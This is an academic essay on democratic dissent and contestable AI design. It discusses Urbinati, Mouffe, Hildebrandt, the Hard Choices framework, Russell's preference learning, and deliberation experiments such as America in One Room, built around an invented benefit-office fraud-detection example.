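In *Democracy Disfigured* (2014), Nadia Urbinati accuses people who defend democracy for making correct decisions of trying to "depoliticize democracy", as Festenstein quotes her. In her view, citizens have equal political power because they are entitled to equal liberty. If they had it only because equal votes produce better decisions, they would lose their claim to it as soon as someone found a more accurate arrangement. Urbinati's fear is reasonable, because Brennan argues this way.

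A defence of democracy based on knowledge need not make equality conditional. The argument against such a defence depends on assuming that it does, but a person can have two reasons for valuing the same thing. Someone may value a friend for both his company and his advice, and keep the friendship when the advice gets worse. Estlund requires both modest reliability and a justification that every qualified point of view can accept. Dewey distrusted the division between what is good in itself and what is good as a means. But equality and accuracy sometimes conflict, and a philosopher who would then keep equal votes and accept some loss of accuracy agrees with Urbinati that equality takes priority.

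On these views, dissent has a purpose other than producing knowledge. Suppose claimants have objected to the strict threshold at every annual hearing for five years, and nobody has offered a new fact or argument since the first. Someone who values hearings only for what people learn from them has a fairly good case for ending them. Urbinati and Mouffe would both let people keep objecting, even if they repeat themselves. For Urbinati, the claimants are still equals living under a rule they reject, and they must remain free to seek a majority against it. For Mouffe, ending the hearings would make a disputed choice look like ordinary administration.

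They also ask for less than Dewey does. Urbinati's view would allow an office to listen respectfully every year and change nothing, as long as the objectors could still win the next election. Her argument also applies more clearly to citizens than to other affected people, such as foreign workers who receive benefits but can't vote.

### Algorithms that declare a winner

Crawford applies Mouffe's ideas to software that ranks and recommends. Such programs choose between competing items and display the winner, usually without any trace of the contest. Amazon tells a customer that people who bought one book also bought another, but not whether they hated it.

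Her most telling case comes from the discussion site Reddit, whose users searched photographs for suspects after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. Hundreds of them voted up a theory that one suspect was a missing university student. Within an hour the mainstream media were naming the student, who had nothing to do with the attack. Some users had disputed the resemblance in the same discussion and called the search a witch hunt, but someone looking only at the vote could have concluded that everyone on the site agreed.

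The case illustrates how a ranking can hide dissent, but it gives little support to Mouffe's view of values, because the users disagreed about a fact. The objectors were right, so displaying their posts more prominently would have left readers better informed, which is a reason Dewey could have given for doing it.

Crawford suggests that sites such as YouTube and Facebook copy Wikipedia, which keeps public pages recording changes to an article and the arguments about them. A site that removed a video would then leave a visible record of the dispute, which would let people see that the decision could have gone the other way. She expects more from this than from demanding that companies publish their algorithms, because companies would keep them secret to protect themselves from competitors and from people gaming the system. But a record alone is not a channel for dissent, since nobody would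 have to answer the objections.

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt proposes requiring companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning to explore and enable other ways of modelling the same person or action. She calls this agonistic machine learning. Engineers must choose a task for the program, a measure of success and data for it to learn from, and different choices produce different pictures of the same person. Even the "ground truth" they check the program against may be doubtful, since doctors, for example, disagree about diagnoses.

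She describes a medical program that rated pneumonia patients as low risk if they had asthma, chest pain or recent heart problems. Doctors recognised at once that these were signs of high risk. Hospitals routinely admitted these patients, and the care they received may explain why they had done comparatively well in the data. The program fitted its data accurately, so testing it on more data of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake.

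In the invented benefit office, one program might predict which claimants are committing fraud, and another might predict which are likely to make an honest mistake on a form. Irregular wages could raise a claimant's score on both. The office would send an investigator if her fraud score was high, but would call to offer help if her mistake score was high. Comparing the two programs would make it obvious that, by predicting fraud, the office had chosen to look for suspects.

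Hildebrandt cites both Mouffe and Dewey, but her reasons are closer to Dewey's. She wants developers to hear the people who will live with a system because those people bring expertise that makes it more robust. She also separates explaining a decision from justifying it. A claimant who accepts the office's explanation of her score can still make a value challenge.

Comparing two programs does not determine which one the office should use. Hildebrandt would have the office listen to claimants before choosing, but it could listen to them all and still keep the fraud detector. For Mouffe, the choice between the programs is the political question, and claimants need a way to contest it as well as a chance to be heard.

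## Dissent as a requirement of system design: the Hard Choices framework

Claimants who want to contest the choice between two programs need to know when the office makes it and whom to tell. In their 2021 paper, Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz divide AI development into four practices, describe a dilemma that developers face in each, and ask them to open channels for objections throughout. Dobbe and colleagues adapt Anderson's idea that dissent in a democracy is a sign that a law may need changing, and treat it as a sign that developers should reconsider a system's specification, which defines its task, inputs and goal.

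### Norms to learn and norms to make

A developer may be unsure what a system ought to do for either of two reasons. Under normative uncertainty, the relevant norms exist and the system could learn them. Under normative indeterminacy, people have not yet agreed on a norm for the situation, so the specification will be incomplete.

The invented benefit office has both problems. Its manual might tell caseworkers that a late payslip is not a sign of fraud. A contractor who never saw the manual could build a program that treats it as one, but he could correct the mistake by reading the manual or studying old case files. The value of finding one more fraud, *v*, is harder to settle. Caseworkers used to follow up a few tip-offs by hand, so before a program could score all 10,000 claimants, nobody had needed to decide how many innocent people it should lead the office to investigate.

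New technology often raises questions of this kind. In his doctoral thesis, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert (2021) points out that "jaywalker" became a category only after cars had changed how roads worked. He expects self-driving cars to create activities that nobody can fully foresee.

The distinction depends on whether people have agreed, not on whether there is a right answer. Someone who thinks deliberation tracks values can accept that nobody has agreed on *v* and still believe that one value of *v* is correct. The framework does not depend on whether a correct value exists. It requires only the weaker claim that a program cannot learn an agreement from old case files if people never reached one.

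### Three readings of a vague boundary

Dobbe and colleagues trace indeterminacy to vagueness, the problem behind the puzzle of the heap of sand. In the office, the vague boundary is the score at which a claimant counts as suspicious. Dobbe and colleagues describe three philosophical readings of such boundaries and pair each with a kind of feedback developers might collect.

| Reading | Where a claimant becomes suspicious | Feedback it favours |
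|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | At an exact score that nobody has found yet | Preference learning: infer what people want from their choices |
| Ontic incomparabilism | At no correct score, because no model captures everything that matters | Refusal: reject the system as unsuitable |
| Semantic indeterminism | Wherever the community's use of the word puts it | Equitable outcomes: measure and reduce bias between groups |

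The Hard Choices paper finds each kind of feedback inadequate alone. Preference learning works badly when people's behaviour is hard to observe, or when observing it would require surveillance. Refusal can stop a harmful system, but the paper expresses doubt that it can produce a fairer arrangement without other kinds of feedback.

Measures of equitable outcomes depend on what people mean by "fair". Suppose that, of the 380 innocent people whom the strict threshold flags, 240 are among 2,000 honest claimants with irregular wages and 140 are among 7,800 with steady wages. The program flags 12 per cent of the first group and just under 2 per cent of the second. Engineers could adjust the program until the rates matched, which many people would call fairer, but the office would still have to decide whether 380 innocent people were too many.

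The pairings are looser than they appear in the table. A person can believe that every boundary is sharp and still refuse to let anyone score her. Dobbe and colleagues also place Mireille Hildebrandt among the thinkers who prefer refusal as a form of feedback, although she wants developers to build and compare alternative models. The scheme is useful mainly as a reminder that a team collecting only one kind of feedback will miss objections that come in another form.

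### Specification and featurization

The framework begins with sociotechnical specification, in which people decide what the system is for, whom it should serve and who will run it. The dilemma at this stage is between inclusion and resolution. If the office invites claimants, their families, investigators and taxpayers' groups, it will hear more of what matters, but someone eventually has to write requirements that a contractor can meet.

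Dobbe and colleagues propose that developers settle in advance any question that would otherwise keep the system from working, and leave the rest for stakeholders to judge according to their own involvement and concerns. In the office, developers would have to agree on what counts as fraud before they could train a program to find it, but they could leave the wording of letters until later.

The rule handles the threshold poorly. The program will run at any setting, so the office could postpone discussing the threshold. But it can't launch the program without choosing a setting, and that setting will apply to every claimant until somebody changes it. A defender of the rule could say that a system isn't working properly if the people it affects have good reason to reject it. The office would then have to discuss *v* before the launch, and a channel for dissent at this stage would let claimants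 challenge the threshold, or the decision to look for fraud at all, before the office signed a contract.

Featurization is the choice of what information the system will use. Developers can leave out something that matters, or include something in the wrong form. If the program has no record of why a person's wages vary, a fruit picker and someone hiding a second job may look identical. If the contractor labels every gap between payslips "undeclared income", the program has the information in the wrong form. Adding data can fix the omission but reduce privacy, for instance if the office starts collecting bank statements to tell the two people apart.

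A channel here would let claimants see the list of inputs and object to items on it. The fruit picker could make an error challenge by explaining what the gaps in her payslips mean, or a value challenge by objecting to any use of irregular wages. Dobbe and colleagues allow for value challenges, because they want developers to reject some technically useful features as inappropriate to the setting. They also say that not designing the system should remain an option if no agreement emerges.

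### Verification and validation

Optimization means adjusting the system until it meets chosen criteria, and the dilemma is between verification and validation. Engineers usually explain verification as checking that they built the system right, meaning to its specification, and validation as checking that they built the right system for the people who need it. Dobbe and colleagues' June 2021 preprint and the version published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* both swap these phrases.

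The longer descriptions beside the phrases mostly follow ordinary usage. In them, verification concerns whether the system meets its specifications, and validation concerns how it performs in its actual setting. However, they list the needs of prospective users under verification, while engineers would normally list them under validation. Readers applying the framework should follow the longer descriptions, except that they should count users' needs as part of validation.

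In the office, verification would confirm that the strict setting flags about 500 people and that roughly 120 of them are committing fraud. Validation would examine what happens to those people afterward. A program could pass verification perfectly and still do badly on validation if, for example, investigations take eight months because the office has too few investigators, and landlords evict some of the innocent claimants in the meantime.

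A team needs both checks, so this is a dilemma only because time and money are limited. A channel for dissent would give claimants a say in what the office tests. They might ask it to count evictions as well as cases of fraud, and to announce beforehand how many evictions would make it end the trial.

### Exit and voice

Integration covers what happens once the system is part of people's lives. Its dilemma is between exit and voice, terms that the economist Albert Hirschman introduced in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm or other organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave (exit), or they can stay and complain (voice). Hirschman associated exit with markets and voice with politics. He warned that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave.

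Dobbe and colleagues want people to have both exit and voice. They ask whether someone can leave a system without risk and find an alternative, and whether those who stay can make proposals, have them considered and learn the outcome. As people become more dependent on a system, exit becomes less realistic and they need voice more.

A benefit claimant can leave only by giving up the money she lives on. If she withdraws an honest claim because she fears an investigation, the office spends less, and an official who looks only at the accounts may conclude that the program prevented a fraud. So a channel for dissent would have to reach people who have dropped out, for example by asking a sample of them why they left.

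Hard Choices also names a quality that developers need in each practice: solidarity in specification, discernment of context in featurization, stewardship in optimization and public accountability in integration. These are sensible qualities in an engineer, but a contractor can't tell from their names which objection should prevail when two groups of claimants want opposite changes.

### A dispute over face recognition, and self-driving cars

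In a 2019 workshop version, which had three stages instead of four practices, Dobbe and colleagues applied the framework to a real dispute. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to compare members of Congress with public arrest photographs. The service wrongly matched some members, and 40 per cent of those it misidentified were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a serious task.

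Dobbe and colleagues think the two sides were applying different ideas of protection. Amazon had designed the service for business customers and judged it against their agreements with the company. The ACLU cared about anyone the police might wrongly stop, and those people had no agreement with Amazon. Like the benefit office's setting, the threshold was a value commitment, and Amazon let each customer choose it.

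The case shows that the framework can explain why two sides fail to address each other's arguments. It offers less evidence on whether developers should build channels for dissent, because the ACLU didn't need one. The ACLU ran its own test and published the results, which most benefit claimants could not do.

Gilbert's thesis, which includes the 2021 paper as a chapter, applies related ideas to fleets of self-driving cars. He asks which effects cities should monitor in the wider transport system, and what feedback should pass between the companies, civil society and the state. He also suggests an "AI clinic", a new kind of institution where people would deliberate about real systems while building them. He later helped devise Reward Reports, documents that record what a learning system is optimising and how this changes.

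The 2021 paper is preliminary by its own description and reports no trial. Neither the Rekognition case nor the work on self-driving cars compares systems developed with and without these channels. The framework is therefore an argument about where objections ought to enter and includes no measurement of their effects.

### Russell's alternative: learn what people prefer

The main rival view comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Gilbert worked. In the principles that Dobbe and colleagues quote, Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. The machine should start out uncertain about those preferences and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

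The uncertainty makes such a machine safer than one with a fixed goal, such as a program with *v* permanently set at 10, because only the uncertain machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Their attempt to do so is evidence that it has misunderstood what they want.

As a simplified example of this learning, suppose a program initially assigns equal probability to *v* being 4 or 10. It records an official's decision on whether to investigate a batch of cases containing 10 frauds and 70 innocent people. Investigating is worthwhile only if 10*v* is greater than 70, so she should investigate if her *v* is 10 but not if it is 4. The program models officials as acting on their values 80 per cent of the time. If she declines, the odds that her *v* is 4 become 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. If she declines a second such batch, they rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent.

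Now a colleague investigates two similar batches. If the program assumes that the whole office shares a single *v*, the odds fall back to 1 to 1, where they began. Yet each official has been completely consistent, and the two just disagree with each other.

The program could instead estimate a separate *v* for each official. It could then estimate with fair confidence that one official's *v* is 4 and the other's is 10, but it would still need a rule for combining them. Averaging them gives 7, which is above 6.5 and so favours the strict threshold. Letting the more cautious official decide favours the lenient threshold. The officials' behaviour gives no basis for deciding which rule is right, or for observing officials instead of claimants.

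Russell has good answers to some of this. A complaint is a form of behaviour, so a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences has a reason to invite complaints and learn from them. Every method needs some way to handle conflicting preferences, and the Hard Choices framework doesn't supply one either. Under it, the office deliberates, but if the meeting ends in disagreement, someone still has to call a vote or decide. Russell could also treat indeterminacy as one more thing to be uncertain about and have the machine estimate what people would want after a good discussion.

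That last answer moves away from what people actually do. A research brief from the IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, distinguishes the preferences people reveal in their choices from ideal preferences. It reports that most widely deployed AI systems rest on the assumption that following people's preferences also means following their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes the dominant approach as assuming that preferences adequately represent values.

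The assumption is risky where people have learned to expect little. Claimants who have objected for years without result may stop objecting, and a program that learns from behaviour could treat their silence as consent. A better program would allow for other explanations, such as fear or exhaustion. But to find out which was true, somebody would probably have to ask the claimants, who would need some assurance that an honest answer wouldn't raise their scores.

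Russell's approach also treats a complaint differently, as evidence of what the claimant wants, which the machine may use to adjust its estimate slightly. She can't insist on a reply or challenge the rule that weighs her preferences against other people's. A channel for dissent could let her do both, and an office could provide one even if its software learned preferences the way Russell proposes.

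### When the hundredth person makes the same complaint

Dobbe and colleagues define dissent as "purposive feedback that lies outside the distribution of previous inputs" and that challenges the grounds for consensus on the specification. In machine learning, an input lies outside a distribution when it is unlike the data a system has already received. By this definition, a claimant who objects to the use of irregular wages is dissenting if she is the first to do so, but apparently not if many others have already made the same objection.

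Yet a hundred similar complaints suggest that a problem is common, whereas one might come from an unusual case. An office that used software to pass only novel complaints to its managers would discard the count of objectors that Anderson valued in majority voting, though it might sincerely believe it was following the framework.

More charitably, "previous inputs" might mean the inputs that developers considered when they wrote the specification. The objection to using irregular wages would then remain outside the distribution, however many people made it, until the office changed the program or gave a reason for keeping it. This reading fits the rest of the paper better, but the definition doesn't specify it, and a contractor could easily build the wrong filter. Defining dissent as disagreement with a decision or its grounds avoids the problem.

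### One person's hard choice and a town's disagreement

The framework takes its name from Chang's idea that a choice is hard when the options are on a par. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that she developed this idea for a single chooser and that they are extending it to groups with different interests and unequal power, but the extension changes more than they admit.

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang denies that hard choices are hard because of ignorance, incommensurable values or incomparable options. Of the two neighbours who disagree about *v*, one is sure that the strict threshold is better, and the other is sure that the lenient one is. Neither regards the thresholds as on a par, so neither faces a hard choice in Chang's sense, although the town has a serious disagreement.

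The thresholds might still be on a par without either neighbour realising it. Both would then be mistaken, and a discussion could show them that reasonable people can choose either threshold. This is perhaps what it means, in the Hard Choices framework, for dissent to "surface parity". But an objection doesn't establish parity, because the objector may be right that one option is worse.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents that work by optimising several objectives at once cannot recognise when options are incommensurable. If he is right, the office can't rely on the program to identify which choices need a public discussion. Objections from outside would be more useful for that, though someone would still have to judge them.

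A group's commitment also differs from an individual's. Chang's graduate creates a reason for herself when she commits to teaching, and she is the one who has to teach. If the office commits to the strict threshold, 260 more innocent people undergo investigations, and the office's commitment alone gives them no reason to accept the decision. They might accept it if they had taken part in making it on fair terms, but that would be because the procedure was fair.

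The framework also combines ideas from Anderson and Chang that are hard to reconcile. Anderson values dissent because it can show that a decision was a mistake. If two thresholds really were on a par, choosing either would not be a mistake, and dissenters could only remind people that they were free to choose again. Developers can avoid this difficulty by dropping parity from the framework, since disagreement and the possibility of error are reason enough to hear objections at all four points.

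### Talk without votes

In Anderson's account, officials listen to complaints partly because voters can remove them from office. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of complaints but include no equivalent of elections, so a company can open a feedback channel, acknowledge the complaints it receives and leave the system unchanged.

The contractor in the benefit case has little reason to do more. Its customer is the office, which can exit by canceling the contract and hiring a competitor. The claimants, who suffer the errors, can't take their business elsewhere. If the contractor earns a fee for each fraud it finds, a successful objection to the strict threshold would also cost it money.

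"Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges that a few technology companies control much of AI research and infrastructure, that developers are themselves subject to the power of others, and that people without effective exit or voice may turn to collective action. It calls for oversight that would support dissent, especially where companies or states run the systems. But it describes channels for dissent in much more detail than what would force anyone to act on an objection.

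The benefit office is at least part of a state, and voters can replace the government that runs it. But 10,000 claimants in a country with 5 million voters make up 0.2 per cent of the electorate, and most voters will never receive a letter from the fraud team. To win an election, or even to frighten a minister, the claimants have to persuade people whom the program doesn't affect. A complaints form that only the contractor reads doesn't reach those people, whereas a public record of objections and replies would help the claimants find allies among them.

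Public pressure of this kind can work. The 2019 workshop version notes that a handful of American cities had banned their own agencies from using face recognition. The cities could do this without persuading Amazon that its threshold was wrong.

Other institutions could give a channel similar force between elections. A law could suspend the program if the office failed to answer an objection within a month, a court could order changes, or the contract could make payment depend on an independent review. Dobbe and colleagues don't recommend any particular law or policy because, they argue, these depend on context just as design does. That is reasonable for a framework meant for many kinds of system, but it leaves the claimant relying on the goodwill of the people she is complaining about.

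## Does deliberation improve value judgments, and does dissent help?

People who want channels for dissent usually expect discussion and objections to lead to better decisions. Researchers can show fairly easily that discussion changes people's minds. Showing that it improves their value judgments is much harder, because there is no agreed answer to compare the new opinions with.

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues describe the ideal comparison as one between people's opinions and those they would hold if they had unlimited information and had reflected on it without limit. Nobody can observe these hypothetical opinions, so researchers measure something else that they hope goes along with better judgment. How convincing a measure seems depends on what one thinks deliberation does.

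| What researchers measure | Position it suits best | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of relevant facts | Deliberation tracks values | Two well-informed people may weigh the same facts differently |
| Whether new opinions last | Deliberation tests values | An opinion may last because nobody challenges it |
| Whether people's policy choices fit their values and beliefs | Deliberation settles values | A cruel policy can fit cruel values |
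| Agreement about what is at issue | Deliberation settles values | The group may have agreed to ignore something important |

These measures match the theories only loosely. Dewey cared about how people judge a decision after living with it, whereas most surveys ask only what they think after discussing it. Mouffe would distrust agreement about what is at issue, because whoever frames the question already has an advantage in the argument. A sceptic who values deliberation for other reasons might care only about whether opponents treat each other better afterwards.

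### A weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll, in which researchers survey a random sample of citizens, bring them together to discuss the issues and then survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, and all but three stayed to the end. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions over the same period but did not join the discussions.

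The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, each with a moderator trained to hide their own views. They read the best arguments for and against 47 proposals, in materials checked by experts with opposing views, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. Each person then rated every proposal from 0 to 10 in a confidential questionnaire, without a show of hands.

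On 26 of the proposals, majorities of Democrats and Republicans had started on opposite sides, with at least 15 per cent of each party at opposite ends of the scale. Some of the changes were very large.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
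| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a bond to use at 18 | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, while the control group's opinions barely changed. Participants who began at 0 or 10 converged on all 26, and significantly more than the control group did on each. The comparison with the control group is needed because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards, so even careless answers would look like moderation in both groups.

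Participants also came to feel warmer toward the opposing party. On a scale where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of the Republican Party rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of the Democratic Party rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings did not change.

Some of this was probably learning about consequences. Democrats who turned against the more expensive proposals talked about the national debt, and they heard from people in other regions that a single minimum wage would not suit every local economy. Fishkin and colleagues think that many partisans had never considered the other side's arguments. They also note that when earlier Deliberative Polls tested information separately from discussion, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

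These changes in opinion don't show whether anyone's values improved. Democrats became more opposed to reducing the number of refugees, and the gap between the parties narrowed only because Republicans moved even further in the same direction. Someone who thinks the United States should admit fewer refugees would conclude that both parties' opinions got worse in Dallas. The sample also excluded undocumented immigrants, the people with the most at stake in the immigration debate, because it included only registered voters. Many participants did, however, have undocumented relatives or acquaintances and spoke about them.

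The new opinions also don't seem to have lasted. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page about the project, participants moderated their political attitudes in the short run. The page includes a question for students about why people ultimately went back to their old views. However, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later and reported significant differences in how they intended to vote, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* If participants did go back to their old views, the weekend may have produced only a passing mood, or it may have produced better judgments that a year of partisan news wore away. Measuring whether opinions last can't distinguish between these explanations.

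### Like-minded groups in Colorado

Discussion can also push people further apart. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, largely liberal Boulder and largely conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met only with people from their own city, mostly in groups of six. Every group discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and a treaty on global warming.

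On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, so the cities ended up further apart. Schkade and colleagues also found that opinions within the groups became more alike, which left fewer dissenters in each group. If each issue had a right answer, at least one city must have moved away from it. The results don't show which city did, or that extreme opinions are worse than moderate ones.

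Sunstein's explanation is that a group of liberals will mostly hear liberal arguments, so its members acquire new reasons for what they already believed. They also compare themselves with the others and adjust their opinions to fit in. In Dallas, the random mixture of people and the balanced materials gave participants arguments from both sides, and the moderators made sure the discussion covered them all. The confidential questionnaires reduced the pressure to conform.

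The two studies differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. However, in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie report that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike. Confidential answers are therefore not enough to prevent polarization, which makes the mixture of people and arguments a somewhat likelier explanation for the results in Dallas.

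Another possibility is that Deliberative Polls rarely polarize people, whatever the subject. Luskin and his co-authors examined small groups in 21 such polls and found no strong or regular tendency for opinions to become uniform, to become more extreme or to move towards those of the more privileged members. The last result, which bears on Lynn Sanders's worry about who gets a hearing, is reassuring about well-run polls, but few parish council or benefit office meetings have trained moderators and a random sample.

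### Agreement about the question

People can disagree about what to do and still agree about what they are choosing between. This matters for voting because it can prevent the inconsistent majorities that Riker described. Suppose three citizens rank the invented benefit office's strict threshold, its lenient threshold and the option of scrapping the program altogether:

- The first prefers strict, then lenient, then scrapping.
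- The second prefers lenient, then scrapping, then strict.
- The third prefers scrapping, then strict, then lenient.

Strict beats lenient by two votes to one, lenient beats scrapping, and scrapping beats strict, so the vote has no winner. Suppose the third citizen still wants to scrap the program but now prefers the lenient threshold to the strict one. Lenient then beats both alternatives, although nobody has changed their first choice.

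The cycle disappears because all three now see the options as points on one line, from most suspicion of claimants to least, and like each option less the further it lies from their favourite. Social scientists call such preferences single-peaked. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) compared participants' rankings before and after several Deliberative Polls and found that the rankings moved closer to this pattern. The changes were larger on issues that had received less public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement about which policy was best did not fully explain the effect.

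This supports the view that deliberation settles values, because a group can hardly settle anything by a vote when its majority preferences form a cycle. But the third citizen may have had a good reason for her original ranking. Perhaps she thought that a half-hearted program deters nobody and ruins a few unlucky people, so the office should either investigate thoroughly or stop. If she left the discussion seeing the options only as harsher or gentler, the group avoided the cycle by losing her objection.

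### Whether reasons and choices fit together

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, point out that a changed opinion is poor evidence of good deliberation because polarization changes opinions too. They instead measure whether the members of a group connect their reasons to their choices in a similar way. In one of their cases, a citizens' jury in Australia considered the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. The jurors sorted statements, such as one that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs, by how much they agreed with them. They also ranked five policies, from surfacing the road to closing it and restoring the land.

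The researchers calculate the Deliberative Reason Index from answers like these in four steps:

1. For each pair of people, work out the correlation between their responses to the statements, *s*. A value of 1 means they sorted the statements identically.
2. Work out the correlation between the same two people's rankings of the policies, *q*.
3. Find how far the pair is from perfect consistency, where *s* and *q* are equal. The distance is the difference between *s* and *q*, ignoring its sign, divided by √2.
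4. Combine the distances for all the pairs into a score for the group. Smaller distances give a higher score, and answers that match only by chance give a score near 0.

Suppose two neighbours agree on most statements about benefit fraud (*s* = 0.8) but rank the policies very differently (*q* = 0.1). Their distance is 0.7/√2, or about 0.5. They talk and discover that they meant different things when they said the system should be fair. Afterwards *s* is 0.2 and *q* is still 0.1, so the distance falls to about 0.07. They now agree about less, but their disagreement about policy makes sense to both of them, and the smaller distance counts as progress on the index.

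The 12 Australian jurors make 66 pairs. Their score rose from −0.07 before the discussion to 0.49 after it. Niemeyer and colleagues think that misleading claims by both developers and environmental campaigners had divided people whose underlying concerns were quite similar. They think the jurors' policy choices came to reflect those concerns after they talked.

The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. The typical gain was about 0.11 on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Groups improved most when they began by building trust and agreeing on their own rules for the discussion, which helped particularly with complex subjects. These results are less certain because only 387 of the 722 participants answered the necessary surveys, and the control group, which did not deliberate, had only 39 people.

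A later study, *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025), added three Swiss cases to make 22 forums with 427 participants. The average improvement was large, at 0.89 standard deviations. Fourteen forums showed a statistically significant improvement, and one got significantly worse. The study also looked for combinations of conditions associated with success or failure. Groups tended to improve little, or to get worse, when their members had a direct stake in the issue and decision-makers were also likely to follow their advice. Short meetings that ended in a vote and included no group-building also did badly.

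The finding about stakes is awkward for anyone who wants affected people to have a say. Only a couple of the forums consisted of affected people, so the finding may not hold up. Even if it does, the low scores may not mean that these groups reasoned worse. A support group for people with a genetic condition may refuse to see an issue the way others do because the others are overlooking something.

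A high score on the index does not make a judgment good. The islanders who banish unmarried mothers might agree that the women are shameful and agree on what to do with them, and their reasoning would then score highly. Niemeyer and colleagues designed the index not to evaluate outcomes. This is consistent with Peter's early view that values have no standard outside the process, but it means the index cannot show whether the islanders are right.

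### Moral dilemmas and a vote on abortion

Most of these forums mixed questions of fact with questions of value. In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) tried to study moral judgment more directly. They gave people dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit the greatest number, and asked whether the action was acceptable. Participants answered alone, then together in groups of four or five, then alone again.

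The groups accepted these actions more often than their members did individually before or after the discussion. In a second experiment, conducted online, participants' anxiety fell during the discussion and stayed lower afterwards. Keshmirian and her colleagues suggest that people find it less stressful to endorse breaking a rule when they are in a group.

Utilitarians may think the groups judged better because they were calmer, but if the anxiety was a response to something really wrong with the action, losing it made the groups' judgment worse. Dewey would want to know whether it was such a response, because he regarded the walker's fear of falling off the log as part of how she assessed her plan. The experiment shows discussion can move moral judgments in a consistent direction, and the reasons people exchange may not be the only cause.

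In 1983, 67 per cent of those voting in an Irish referendum approved the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave a foetus a right to life equal to the mother's. In 2016 the government set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. The members spent five weekends on abortion, hearing from lawyers, doctors, campaigners on both sides and women who described their own experiences.

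In April 2017, 87 per cent of the members who voted wanted to change or remove the amendment, and 64 per cent thought women should be able to have an abortion without giving a reason, though most of these members supported a limit in weeks. Many politicians had expected more cautious recommendations. In a referendum in May 2018, 66 per cent voted for repeal.

The similar percentages suggest that the assembly was a good guide to what the wider public would accept, but they aren't evidence that either was right. Two-thirds of voters had chosen the opposite in 1983, so if the question has a correct answer, at least one of the two majorities, the 1983 one or the later one, was wrong. Someone who thinks that deliberation settles values can say that the country decided the question twice, the second time on fairer terms, after hearing from women who had little voice the first time.

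A Deweyan would emphasise the 35 years in between, when people found out what living under the amendment was like. In 2012, for example, Savita Halappanavar died of sepsis after a Galway hospital refused to end her pregnancy while she was miscarrying. Supporters of the amendment blamed her death on poor medical care. They could also object to judging laws by people's experience of living under them, because a foetus may have interests but cannot report how the new law affects it.

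### Dissenters and hidden information

Experiments on dissent mostly use tasks with a right answer. Psychologists often give each member of a group different information so that everyone starts out with the wrong answer. Suppose three officials must choose between two contractors. All three know about the first contractor's four merits. The second contractor has six, but each official knows about only two, and no two officials know about the same one. Each therefore prefers the first contractor by four merits to two, although their combined information favors the second by six to four.

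If nobody in a group disagrees, the group will probably choose the first option and stop discussing. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the right candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did significantly better, even if none of them favoured the right candidate, and better still if one of them did.

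The main reason was that groups whose members disagreed discussed the candidates more intensively. They were also somewhat less inclined to dwell on what everyone already knew. This supports Anderson's claim that dissenters are useful even when they are wrong, because a mistaken objection can lead others to share information they had kept to themselves.

An organisation with few dissenters might appoint a devil's advocate to argue for a minority opinion. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared three versions of this role with dissenters who really held the minority opinion. The sincere dissenters stimulated more and better ideas than any of the three. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. Perhaps, after hearing the devil's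 advocate, people felt they had dealt with the other side. The invented office should therefore be wary of asking a member of staff to speak for claimants instead of inviting claimants to speak for themselves.

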